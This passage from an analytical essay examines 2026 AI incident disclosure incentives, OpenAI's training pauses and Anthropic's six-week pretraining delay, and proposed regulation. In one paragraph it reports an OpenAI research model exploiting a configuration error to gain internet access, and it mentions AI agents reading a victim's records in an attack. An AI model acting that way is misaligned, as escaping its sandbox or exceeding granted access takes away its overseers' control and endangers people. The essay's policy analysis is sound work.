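California's lawsuit gives the argument some support. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and Bonta used it to argue that the July attack was part of a pattern. OpenAI's spokesman complained that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab had found, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Google also made its disclosure only after a newspaper inquired, as one would expect if companies thought that openness would hurt them.

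But these examples mostly concern legal risk, and there is little sign that customers or investors punished the companies. OpenAI earned record revenue in the third quarter, which began just before the attack. Anthropic's slower growth in the same quarter has other likely explanations, and investors still bought its shares in November.

OpenAI's case is also a poor test of whether developers will disclose incidents voluntarily. The company came forward within about a day of discovering its connection to the attack, and it deserves credit for its detailed account of what went wrong, but Hugging Face had already told the public and the police about the attack.

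If, hypothetically, reporting an accident costs a developer $50 million, and hiding it costs $500 million if someone else finds out, then hiding it costs less on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. Hugging Face has the expertise to notice and investigate an intrusion, but a small shop might never realise that an AI agent had read its customer records. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation does little to change this calculation for a large developer.

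Disclosure also benefits others in ways the developer isn't paid for. Possible victims can check their systems, and Anthropic found its three attacks in a review it carried out after OpenAI had admitted its own. Requiring every developer to report would spread the legal risk more evenly. Companies would still need a reason to look for accidents, because they can't report what they haven't noticed.

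If customers mostly ignored the attacks, they punished OpenAI neither for being open nor for poor testing. Most of the visible outside pressure in this episode came from the victim, the courts and public officials.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI first paused training in August, when it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account of the incident on 26 August.

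OpenAI had to pause training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. The public learned of this only later that month, from reports such as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) on 24 October. If the 1 October date is right, OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for about three weeks while outsiders had reason to think training was still paused.

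Anthropic also slowed some of its work in the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry, and serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model.

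According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, was moving more than 100 others, and repaired more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Many of the vulnerabilities may have been minor, but they matter because keeping a model in-house restricts access to it only if the company's own security is good.

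The delay is a real concession because Anthropic was giving up time while its competitors were close. Amodei points out that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require the delay, and the company did more on its own than thezvi had expected after reading its prospectus a month earlier.

Anthropic's sacrifice was limited because it continued its smaller research projects and could keep selling its existing models. Outsiders learned of the delay only after it had begun, and would find it hard to confirm that the company had otherwise been ready to start training in November.

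Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which is evidence against the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down. The rise is not enough to conclude that investors like delays, because one day's price can reflect other news, and some buyers may have hoped that the regulation Amodei was calling for would hold back competitors.

Amodei doesn't want to rely on voluntary pauses and has proposed a federal law requiring companies to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, and to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The law would also block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. These rules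 would cover much of what SB 53 leaves to the developer, though they would also suit a company that already lets evaluators work inside it.

Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI systems could surpass human intelligence, which might not interrupt any training now under way. In early December, Anthropic's delay was still in force, and Amodei had said he would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. Anthropic will make that decision itself, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials the power to stop a training run.
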